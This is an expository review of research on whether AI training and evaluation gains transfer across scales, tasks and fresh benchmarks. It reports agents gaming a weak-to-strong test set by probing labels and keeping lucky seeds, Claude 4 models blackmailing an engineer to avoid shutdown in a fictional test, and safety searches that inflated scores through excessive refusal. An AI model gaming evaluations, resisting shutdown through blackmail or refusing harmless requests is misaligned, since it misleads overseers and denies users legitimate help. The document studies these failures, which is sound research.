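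Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, which rules out human review inside a fast loop. Review by a model is much cheaper. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 Django patches that had passed Verified's tests. According to stronger tests and a recheck of the labels, 55 of them were wrong. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 9 cents on average, but even at high effort the model accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and no other model or setting did better. The true failure rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 patches the issue may not require what the failing test checks. The prompt also limited rejections to functional faults and unmet requirements, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could judge quality as a maintainer does.

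### Merges in working projects

Records of real pull requests avoid the artificial setting of METR's review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers pull requests that people and agents opened in five repositories between January and June 2025. The projects merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of people's, a ratio close to METR's. But people and agents don't take on the same tasks, and maintainers can often see whether a person or an agent opened the request. Among requests with no third-party approval, the projects merged 61% of people's and 12% of agents', which suggests that many of the human authors were insiders.

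Merge rates in working projects are also a poor guide to whether agents are improving. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that merge rates rose for some agent tasks, such as implementing functions, fell for others, and held steady for fixing typos. It suggests that developers may be learning to use agents well in some areas and reviewing their work more strictly in others. Either could change the merge rate even if the agents stayed the same.

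Merged agent code seems to last about as well as human code. In a sample of 26,283 merged requests, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex within 90 days at about half the human rate and changes by Devin at about 1.3 times that rate. The revert rates for three other agents were indistinguishable from the human rate. These figures cover only patches that reviewers accepted, and a project reverts a faulty change only if someone notices the fault.

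Reviewers sometimes merge fixes that don't help. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged fixes that were supposed to make software faster, and 9 of them gave no significant improvement or made it slower. Tests accompanied 28 of the fixes, but in 17 cases they passed on the old code too, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. FrontierCode checks for this by running an agent's tests on the original code and requiring them to fail. A project could add the same check to its review with almost no extra work.

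## Gains that do not carry over to larger models or other tasks

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed the same patches that the SWE-bench grader had scored, so only the judge changed. Researchers usually need a result to hold under larger changes. They search on a small model, with short runs and a single dataset, and then apply what they found to a larger model or a different kind of task. A gain that recurs with every new seed in the original setup can still shrink, disappear or become a loss in the new one.

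### What a small search is worth

Small experiments let researchers try more ideas for the same money. The benefit to the large model depends on how well effects at the two scales agree. Let ρ be the correlation between a change's effect on the small model and its effect on the large one, across all the changes a team might try. Suppose that effects follow a bell curve around zero with the same standard deviation at both scales, and ignore noise. The best guess at a change's effect on the large model is then ρ times its effect on the small one. If ρ is 0.5, the best change found on the small model is expected to give about half as much gain on the large one.

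Some changes that improve the small model will make the large model worse. If ρ is 0.5, the chance of this is 28% for a change that gained 1τ on the small model and 7% for the best of 100 changes, which gained about 2.5τ.

Searching on the small model can still be the better use of compute. Suppose one run on the large model takes as much compute as 20 runs on the small one, so a team can test either five changes on the large model or 100 on the small one. The best of five changes tested on the large model leads by 1.16τ on average. The best of 100 tested on the small model leads by 2.51τ there, and by 1.25τ on the large model if ρ is 0.5. The small search does better whenever ρ is above about 0.46. But a team starting on a new kind of change doesn't know ρ, and can measure it only by testing the same changes at both scales.

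### Training settings that reversed

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design an image classifier over about ten weeks and 100 experiments. Each experiment changed one thing, and the agent kept the change if it beat the best result so far. The agent first worked with a network of 5.8 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image. The researchers then moved it to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and let the network grow to 22 million weights. The agent carried its settings over, and three of them turned out to be wrong. The table shows how many points of accuracy each technique added or removed.

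| Technique | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million weights | CIFAR-100, 22 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (training toward slightly uncertain answers) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Drop-path (skipping random parts of the network in training) | −0.46 | +0.60 |

All three techniques make it harder for a network to memorize its training images. They tend to lower accuracy when the network is too small to fit the data and raise it when the network is large enough to memorize them. The second network was nearly four times as large, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, so both differences favor memorization. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't show which one caused the reversals.

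Chance may also have contributed. The label-smoothing result on CIFAR-10 is weak because 0.13 points is only about 13 images in 10,000, and the agent never proposed rerunning an experiment with several seeds. The other two reversals involve larger effects in both directions. The agent went back to its old settings only after the researchers told it to re-tune for the new scale. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the dataset and model size behind every accepted change, and retesting the most important changes when the dataset or model size is different.

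The last stage of the project has a similar problem with short runs. The agent compared ideas on ImageNet after 100 passes through the data and accepted two of 18, which together raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. Training the starting network for 300 passes instead raised its accuracy by 1.35 points, about five times the gain from the two ideas. The team never trained the network with both ideas for 300 passes, so nobody knows whether its lead of 0.26 points would last. That network also had 20% more weights than the starting network.

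### From 0.23 to 0.97 on small models

Two projects from Anthropic's Fellows Program tested transfer more directly. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are. The metric is performance gap recovered (PGR):

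PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here *teacher* is the weak model's accuracy, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75. If the student only matches the teacher's 60%, the PGR is 0.

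The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights, chosen partly because a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

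The 0.97 was measured on the same test set that the agents used to search for methods. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out the correct labels of individual examples by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. The methods' results on tasks that the agents hadn't searched on are better evidence than the 0.97.

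### Math, coding and Claude Sonnet 4

The team applied two of the methods that the agents had found on chat data to judging math answers and computer programs. They could retune a method's settings but not alter its steps. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, where it still achieved twice the PGR of the human-tuned methods. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made performance on coding worse. This second method depended heavily on the strong model's guesses before any training, which were much less accurate for code than for math.

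The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about helpful replies. It added 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. The method with a PGR of 0.97 was not tested at that scale, because the team tried only one.

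The method's design suggests why it failed. It first prompts the untrained strong model, in several wordings, to judge which of two replies is better. It then estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example, and combines the two by Bayes' rule into a corrected label. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the corrected label relies on the strong model's own judgment. The student trains on these labels, and the cycle runs twice. On the production data, Sonnet 4's judgments were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues had prompted the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have produced a clearer judgment.

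This is weak evidence about the effect of model size itself, because the trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, and a result within the noise doesn't rule out a small real gain. But in both failures the method relied on the strong model's untrained judgment, which was much less informative in the new setting than in the original search.

The project also exposed a weakness in the common practice of checking such methods on harder questions. When agents worked directly on the math data, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct. On the coding data, they grouped programs by which model seemed to have written them, because some groups were right more often than others. These shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions that the team had set aside, probably because the team had built both sets in the same way, but they are useless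 on any dataset built differently. The team therefore searched only on the chat data, where it had found fewer shortcuts, and kept math and coding for checking.

### Several benchmarks at once

The second project, from August 2026, spread the search over several tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each method was a program that trained an open model of 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

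The agents received scores on three to five benchmarks per failure but never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the team computed how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents maximized the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so a trick that works on only one benchmark scores zero. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% would rank below one that closed 10% on all three, even though its ordinary average is 60%.

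Each of the ten failures also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never learned about, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. This is stronger evidence when the held-out benchmark differs more from those used in the search. For power seeking, it was a set of new games from a benchmark already in the search. The difference was much larger for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing. The search used ordinary prompts, while the held-out test had the model acting as an agent with tools.

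The team then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model converses with the target and tries to provoke bad behavior, and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

The August results are more encouraging than April's, but the two studies used different standards for success. The August methods only had to beat an untrained model, and by that standard April's PGR of 0.47 on coding would also count as a success.

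A follow-up by Chen and colleagues suggests that much of the gain at the top of the leaderboard did not carry over. They audited methods from different ranks for two failures, and lower scores are safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
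| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audits came between the bottom-ranked and middle-ranked methods. Going from the middle to the top added 0.4 points for prompt injection and nothing for deception. With four methods for each failure, the team can't tell whether the gains stop or only slow down. The top method was also the best of about 150 on noisy scores, which would produce some flattening by itself.

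The methods also hurt performance on other tasks. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but its tests were so small that only a loss of roughly 11 to 13 points would count as clear. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a length limit, scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten, even though some of the ten searches shared a starting model.

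### What happens with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by having a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training. The difference is very large, but it comes from a single run.

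They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its own team's benchmark. They then scored each team's winning method on three measures the team hadn't optimized: two other jailbreak benchmarks and the share of harmless requests the model still answered. Each winning method's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

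Single benchmarks also rewarded excessive refusal, because the easiest way to look safe on a list of harmful requests is to refuse more requests of every kind. On HarmBench, one of the three, methods that the team rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. In the worst cases, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

These experiments vary only the number of benchmarks, so they support the claim better than a comparison of the April and August projects would. Those projects also differ in their problem, models and submission rules. Adding benchmarks doesn't guarantee a general method, though, because several benchmarks can share a flaw.

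### Models up to 4.7 times larger

Chen and colleagues reran the chosen training programs on larger models to test whether the gains carried over. The table lists the models they used and how much of the gap the best method closed on the benchmarks from the search.

| Failure | Gap closed in the search | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |
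| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2.0 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2.0 |
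| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2.0 |

The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted on the larger models in all ten cases. In four of them, the larger model also came from a different developer, which is a harder test than a bigger version of the same model. In the audits, the trained larger models were at least as safe as the untrained ones. The audit results matter because the team had used the held-out benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to carry forward, but had not used the audits to select anything.

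The range of model sizes is narrow, however. Half of the larger models were about twice the size of the small one, and none had more than 14 billion weights. In the *LinMix* experiments, by contrast, the gap in training cost was about 8,500-fold. A method that works at both 2 billion and 9 billion weights has passed a useful check, but it may still fail on a frontier model.

### Searching again on the large model

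A team with enough computing power can avoid the transfer problem by searching on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues did this with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. They did not reuse the methods found on small models. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, wrote sets of training data and tested more than 50 of them in about 60 hours, using a Petri audit that scored all ten failures together. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. According to Anthropic, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full alignment training.

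This shows that a fast loop can run on a model close to the frontier, but it gives less evidence about how general the result is. The audit that produced the 65% also guided the search, so the figure is the best of more than 50 validation scores. The team didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In searches on two open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, twelve agents with eight GPUs each worked on each model for a week. That is about 16,000 GPU-hours per model if the GPUs were always busy, compared with at most about 2,400 for the ten small searches together. Both large searches improved all ten behaviors. On the 32-billion-weight model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 out of 100 but was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6. The large searches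 were as prone to raising scores through refusals as the small ones.

### Training close to the evaluation

Anthropic ran into a related problem with its own models. When placed in a fictional company that planned to shut them down, some Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. That training had been enough for chatbots, but its effect did not carry over to agents that use tools and act by themselves.

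To fix this, the team generated tens of thousands of training scenarios like those in the test, each offering an AI an unethical way to reach its goal. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
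| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the AI takes no action because the dilemma is the user's. The data looks very different from the test, yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that was built to resemble the test.

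The two kinds of training differed most on tests that resembled neither. Training on the similar scenarios lowered misbehavior on the blackmail test and related tests, but not on Anthropic's held-out automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. Released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the similar scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

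Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test produced shallow generalization, as training on MuSR problems did for Olmo 3. It also makes the test less useful for judging safety. Developers use the test to sample how a model behaves under pressure, and once the model has trained on similar scenarios, a good score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training risky unless the problem really is narrow, such as one specific jailbreak.

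### Which changes carry over

No one has measured ρ for a broad range of changes, but the cases fit a few patterns. Settings such as mixup and drop-path balance a network's size against its data, so they need retuning whenever either changes. Structural choices may carry over better. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, a deeper network beat a wider one with the same number of weights on CIFAR-10, and a test on CIFAR-100 with the larger network gave the same result. The agent's biggest improvement, 21 of the 27 points it gained on CIFAR-10, came from adding a feedforward layer to each block, which transformers of every size already have. An effect that large is unlikely to reverse, since every reversal in the project involved less than a point.

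Methods that exploit a model's existing knowledge work only where the model has that knowledge. They can therefore fail on a harder task, as the second-best weak-to-strong method did on code, or fail on small models but work on large ones. Wen and colleagues report that ideas involving reinforcement learning and in-context learning (giving the model examples in its prompt) mostly failed on their small models, and might succeed on more capable ones. A fast, low-compute loop discards such ideas. In the August project, reinforcement learning was rare among the 1,601 proposed methods because each had only 30 minutes on one GPU. Researchers are unlikely to retry an idea that failed a small-scale test, so this error is harder to catch than a false gain, which is exposed when someone tries it at scale.

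Variety also seems to help, both in the benchmarks that guide a search and in the training data. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat prompts, models improved somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The evidence again covers few scales, since the team worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium models. It saw improvements in every later release that used the techniques, but says it has no systematic evidence on how they scale.

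Measuring ρ directly would take more large runs than most teams can afford. If a team tested ten changes at both scales and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, which is compatible with no transfer. Testing thirty changes would narrow it to between 0.2 and 0.7. A reinforcement learning run for the largest Olmo 3 model costs $190,000, so testing thirty changes on it would cost $5.7 million. The sample would have to include changes that did badly on the small model, because a team that tests only the best ones on the large model never learns which of the rejected changes would have worked.

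## How many reported gains survive a retest

Nobody knows what share of the gains reported in AI research would survive a retest. There is no register of reported gains to sample from, and companies rarely publish the changes they accept or reject. Researchers have instead retested groups of published methods in one setup, rebuilt old benchmarks with new questions, and checked whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Published methods are an unusual sample, because their inventors chose to report them and other researchers thought them worth checking. Results from them may not apply to the many small edits in a fast loop.

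In a 2020 audit, Musgrave and colleagues reported that several years of claimed advances in metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together, had been marginal at best. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested many proposed modifications of the transformer, the network design behind language models, and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. More recent audits cover post-training, optimizers and, to a lesser extent, scaffolds.

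### Nineteen variants of one post-training method

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Researchers have since proposed many variants, most of which change only the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimize. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds each and the same data and software throughout. Li tested the models on 1,319 grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

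None of the 19 variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse, by 11.5 points. With 19 comparisons, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about one worthless variant by chance, so Li divided the rate by 19, which also makes real gains harder to detect. DPO's score varied by 2.3 points between seeds, and if a variant's score varied as much, it would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass. The audit shows that none of these changes is worth much more than about 6 points in this setup, but it can't rule out gains of 1 to 3 points.

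The best variant, ORPO, led DPO by 4.1 points and would have passed without the correction. ORPO adds supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization, and that addition could account for its entire lead, since supervised fine-tuning alone scored 54.4% in Li's main comparison and ORPO scored 53.9%.

Li also compared methods on larger models, where their order reversed. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

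| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Li attributes the reversal to model size, but much of it depends on how the grader extracts the answer. The main score counts only answers in the expected format. Under a looser extraction rule, the 7-billion-weight SimPO model loses 4.9 points and the fine-tuned one gains 3.9, which leaves them at about 81% and 80%. A software bug in the audit also made repeated runs ignore the seed. After fixing it, Li confirmed the rankings on models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights but did not rerun the largest.

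Training on GSM8K-style problems helped little on other tests. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. The gains on GSM8K were large and repeatable, but by these measures they were mostly proxy overfitting.

An audit at Google gave similar results with a different model and different tasks. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms that train a model on human preferences, in more than 3,500 runs on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. Each algorithm got the same compute budget, and the team tried three values for each of three settings, chosen after consulting the algorithms' inventors. Simple methods performed best, including DPO and a version of REINFORCE,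 which dates from 1992. PPO, a more complicated method that was once the standard choice, was not among the best.

However, the Google ranking is coarse. A language model judged whether each trained model's answers beat the starting model's, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that this judge was right 70% of the time. At that accuracy, a true difference of 10 points in win rate shrinks to 4 points. With 200 prompts per comparison, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the test can separate good algorithms from poor ones but can't rank the good ones. In a smaller check, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that four DPO variants, including ORPO, did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews.

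### Choosing training data at random

Another popular way to improve post-training is to select the best examples from a large pool. Random selection, which takes almost no compute, is the natural baseline. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested published selection methods on two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, picking 10,000 or 50,000 examples. No method consistently beat random selection by more than 1%. Most results fell within the range of five random draws, and a few were worse than the worst draw.

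In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) varied the data source, the number of examples and the test. Data-selection methods that won in one setup often lost to random selection in another. Selecting the data could also cost more than training on all of it.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) extended the comparison to millions of examples. Many methods again fell short of random selection, but one, RDS, beat it even when both had the same amount of compute, so the two audits above don't show that selection is useless. The ranking of methods also differed from the one in smaller studies, so an audit can itself be a small-scale proxy that gives the wrong answer about larger runs.

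### Optimizers that promised to halve the cost of pretraining

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training data into changes to the model's weights. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models, and many papers claim that a new optimizer trains a model to the same quality with half the data or less. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten other optimizers against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

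The team tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. In a recipe that several of the earlier papers had used as their baseline, adjusting only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as had been claimed for most new optimizers.

To measure speed, the team fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss L on held-out text as a function of D, the number of training tokens:

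L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where α, B and β are fitted separately for each model size. If a rival reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens, and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the rival's speedup is 1.3. The table compares the claims with the results.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Up to 520 million weights | 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
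| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | below 1.2 on average for its type | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |

Soap's claim was the closest to the truth, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's peak learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, so the best rate they found for AdamW was lower than it would have been with proper shuffling.

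On a log scale, the highest speedup in the audit, 1.4, is about half the claimed speedup of 2, and a speedup of 1.1 is about a seventh. At 1.2 billion weights, the lower loss also didn't improve the average score on ten downstream benchmarks, which was 67.2% for AdamW, 67.0% for Muon and 66.7% for a third optimizer. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. But that is a long extrapolation, and Kimi K2, a much larger model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

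A second audit, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), produced a different ranking, with AdEMAMix and Mars at the top. Wen and Hall's team suspects that batch size explains most of the difference. The second audit's most carefully tuned runs processed at most 100,000 tokens per update, while the team's own runs processed at least 400,000. Small batches are noisy, which favors optimizers that average out noise. Both audits found real improvements over AdamW, but a developer choosing an optimizer has to know which audit's conditions are closer to their own.

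### Scaffolds, and how the three areas compare

Audits of scaffolds have covered fewer published methods. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested three open-source scaffolds on investment-banking tasks with two models. The choice of scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time, and none of the three was best with both models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found that a design that plans before executing did not help on tasks that involve reading files, contrary to the researchers' prediction before the experiment.

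Changing the model usually matters more than changing the scaffold. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 49.0% to 73.2%. With GPT-4o, an older model, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, a difference more than half as large as the gain from changing the model. Developers reported these figures themselves and did not all test under the same conditions.

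The three areas don't share a unit, so their survival rates can't be compared exactly. Pretraining optimizers kept between a seventh and a half of the twofold speedup usually claimed, and several still beat a tuned baseline. In post-training, Li could not establish any gain from new loss functions, and most data-selection methods did no better than chance. For scaffolds, the closest figure to a survival rate comes from Ding and colleagues, who could not attribute about a third of the average gain to extra compute or overfitting.

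Part of the difference between pretraining and post-training may come from measurement. A pretraining loss is averaged over so many tokens that Wen and Hall's team could treat a change of 0.003, about a tenth of a percent, as meaningful. A score on 1,319 math problems has a standard error of more than a percentage point, even before counting variation between training runs. Researchers who compare optimizers by pretraining loss are therefore less likely to mistake luck for a gain, though the audit shows that a weak baseline can still mislead them.

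### New questions for old tests

Besides auditing whether a technique works, researchers can check whether a model's score is real by testing the model on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by hired workers and modeled on GSM8K. The two sets were matched on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

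Accuracy fell by as much as 8% from GSM8K to the new problems in GSM1k, and some model families, such as Phi and Mistral, did worse at nearly every size. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Several less-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k, as one would expect if their developers had tuned them for GSM8K. Overfitted models could still reason, though. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

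Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models' developers may have filtered test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. The team favors the second explanation because it doubts that Mistral would have filtered the data for only its largest model.

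GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automatically built new versions of harder tests. For each problem, a language model writes a template with blanks, a program that fills them with valid values, and a program that computes the answer. The programs must reproduce the original answer before they can generate new problems. Six specialists with doctoral training checked 220 of the competition problems and accepted them all. The table shows the results for 16 models from 2025 alongside those from GSM1k and a refreshed coding benchmark.

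| Original test | New questions | Models | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Written by people (GSM1k) | Open and closed models tested in 2024 | from little or none (leading models) to −8% (worst models) |
| GSM8K | Generated (*VeRA*) | 16 models | +0.4 points |
| AIME 2024 | Generated (*VeRA*) | 16 models | −14.2 points |
| AIME 2025 | Generated (*VeRA*) | 16 models | about −7 points |
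| Beyond-AIME | Generated (*VeRA*) | 16 models | almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified | Newer bug reports (SWE-bench-Live) | One agent | −24.0 points |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of AIME 2024, and their average score fell from 84.5% to 70.3%. Scores barely changed on Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard but has circulated much less. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models were familiar with the AIME problems, and the smaller drop on the newer contest is consistent with this. Changing the numbers may also make some problems harder, because contest writers choose values that allow a neat solution. In the team's examples, models applied a shortcut from the original problem to numbers for which it no longer worked. They may have remembered the shortcut or made a common mistake.

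Contests held after a model's release give a similar figure. *MathArena* (2025) compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and found that many models did 10% to 20% better on the older one than expected. *Test of Time* (2025) used less popular math and physics questions and found little difference in accuracy between those dated before and after each model's training cutoff, with some models doing slightly better on the later ones. Inflation therefore seems to be concentrated in famous tests, which developers are also most likely to use as proxy metrics.

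The drop on coding tasks is the largest and the hardest to interpret. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of the newer tasks in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), with the same settings. Human reviewers had removed unclear or unfair tasks from Verified, so some of the 24-point drop must come from that filtering. Unfamiliar projects explain little of it, since the agent solved 23.0% of the new tasks from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.9% of those from other projects, which were generally smaller.

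### Did the ranking of models hold?

A gain can be real even if scores fall on new questions, because two models that each lose 14 points are still the same distance apart. In the ImageNet study, scores fell on new images but the ranking held. Among the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, scores on the old and new problems had a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order, but some models moved a long way in the ranking. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a refreshed test of models that handle images and text, also largely preserved the overall order, though agreement was weaker for individual skills than for the average.

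*BenchChecker* (2026) compares scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after removing tasks that it identifies as contaminated. The drop was 42.5% for models released in 2023 but 5.2% for those released in 2025, and models with higher scores lost less. Scores therefore improved proportionally more from 2023 to 2025 on the remaining tasks than on the full benchmark. This is reassuring, but newer models may also have trained on the remaining tasks, since all the fixes are public and newer training data had more time to include them.

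Rankings are least reliable between systems that score within a few points of each other, which is where developers most need them. A rank correlation of 0.81 across 16 models still means that many adjacent models can swap ranks.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index combines

If developers improved each benchmark score by tricks that worked only there, a model's score on one benchmark would reveal little about its score on another. In fact it reveals a lot. Epoch AI uses this regularity to combine 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who took different tests. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is roughly

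1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty D = 150 and slope a = 0.1, a model with capability 160 would score 73%. Models tested on several benchmarks put the difficulties on a common scale, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It can also measure progress after scores on old benchmarks reach their ceiling.

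Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks, using a separate set of 39 models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from its results on other benchmarks. Its predictions ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly when the models were at least 5 points apart, and 88.0% when they were at least 2 points apart.

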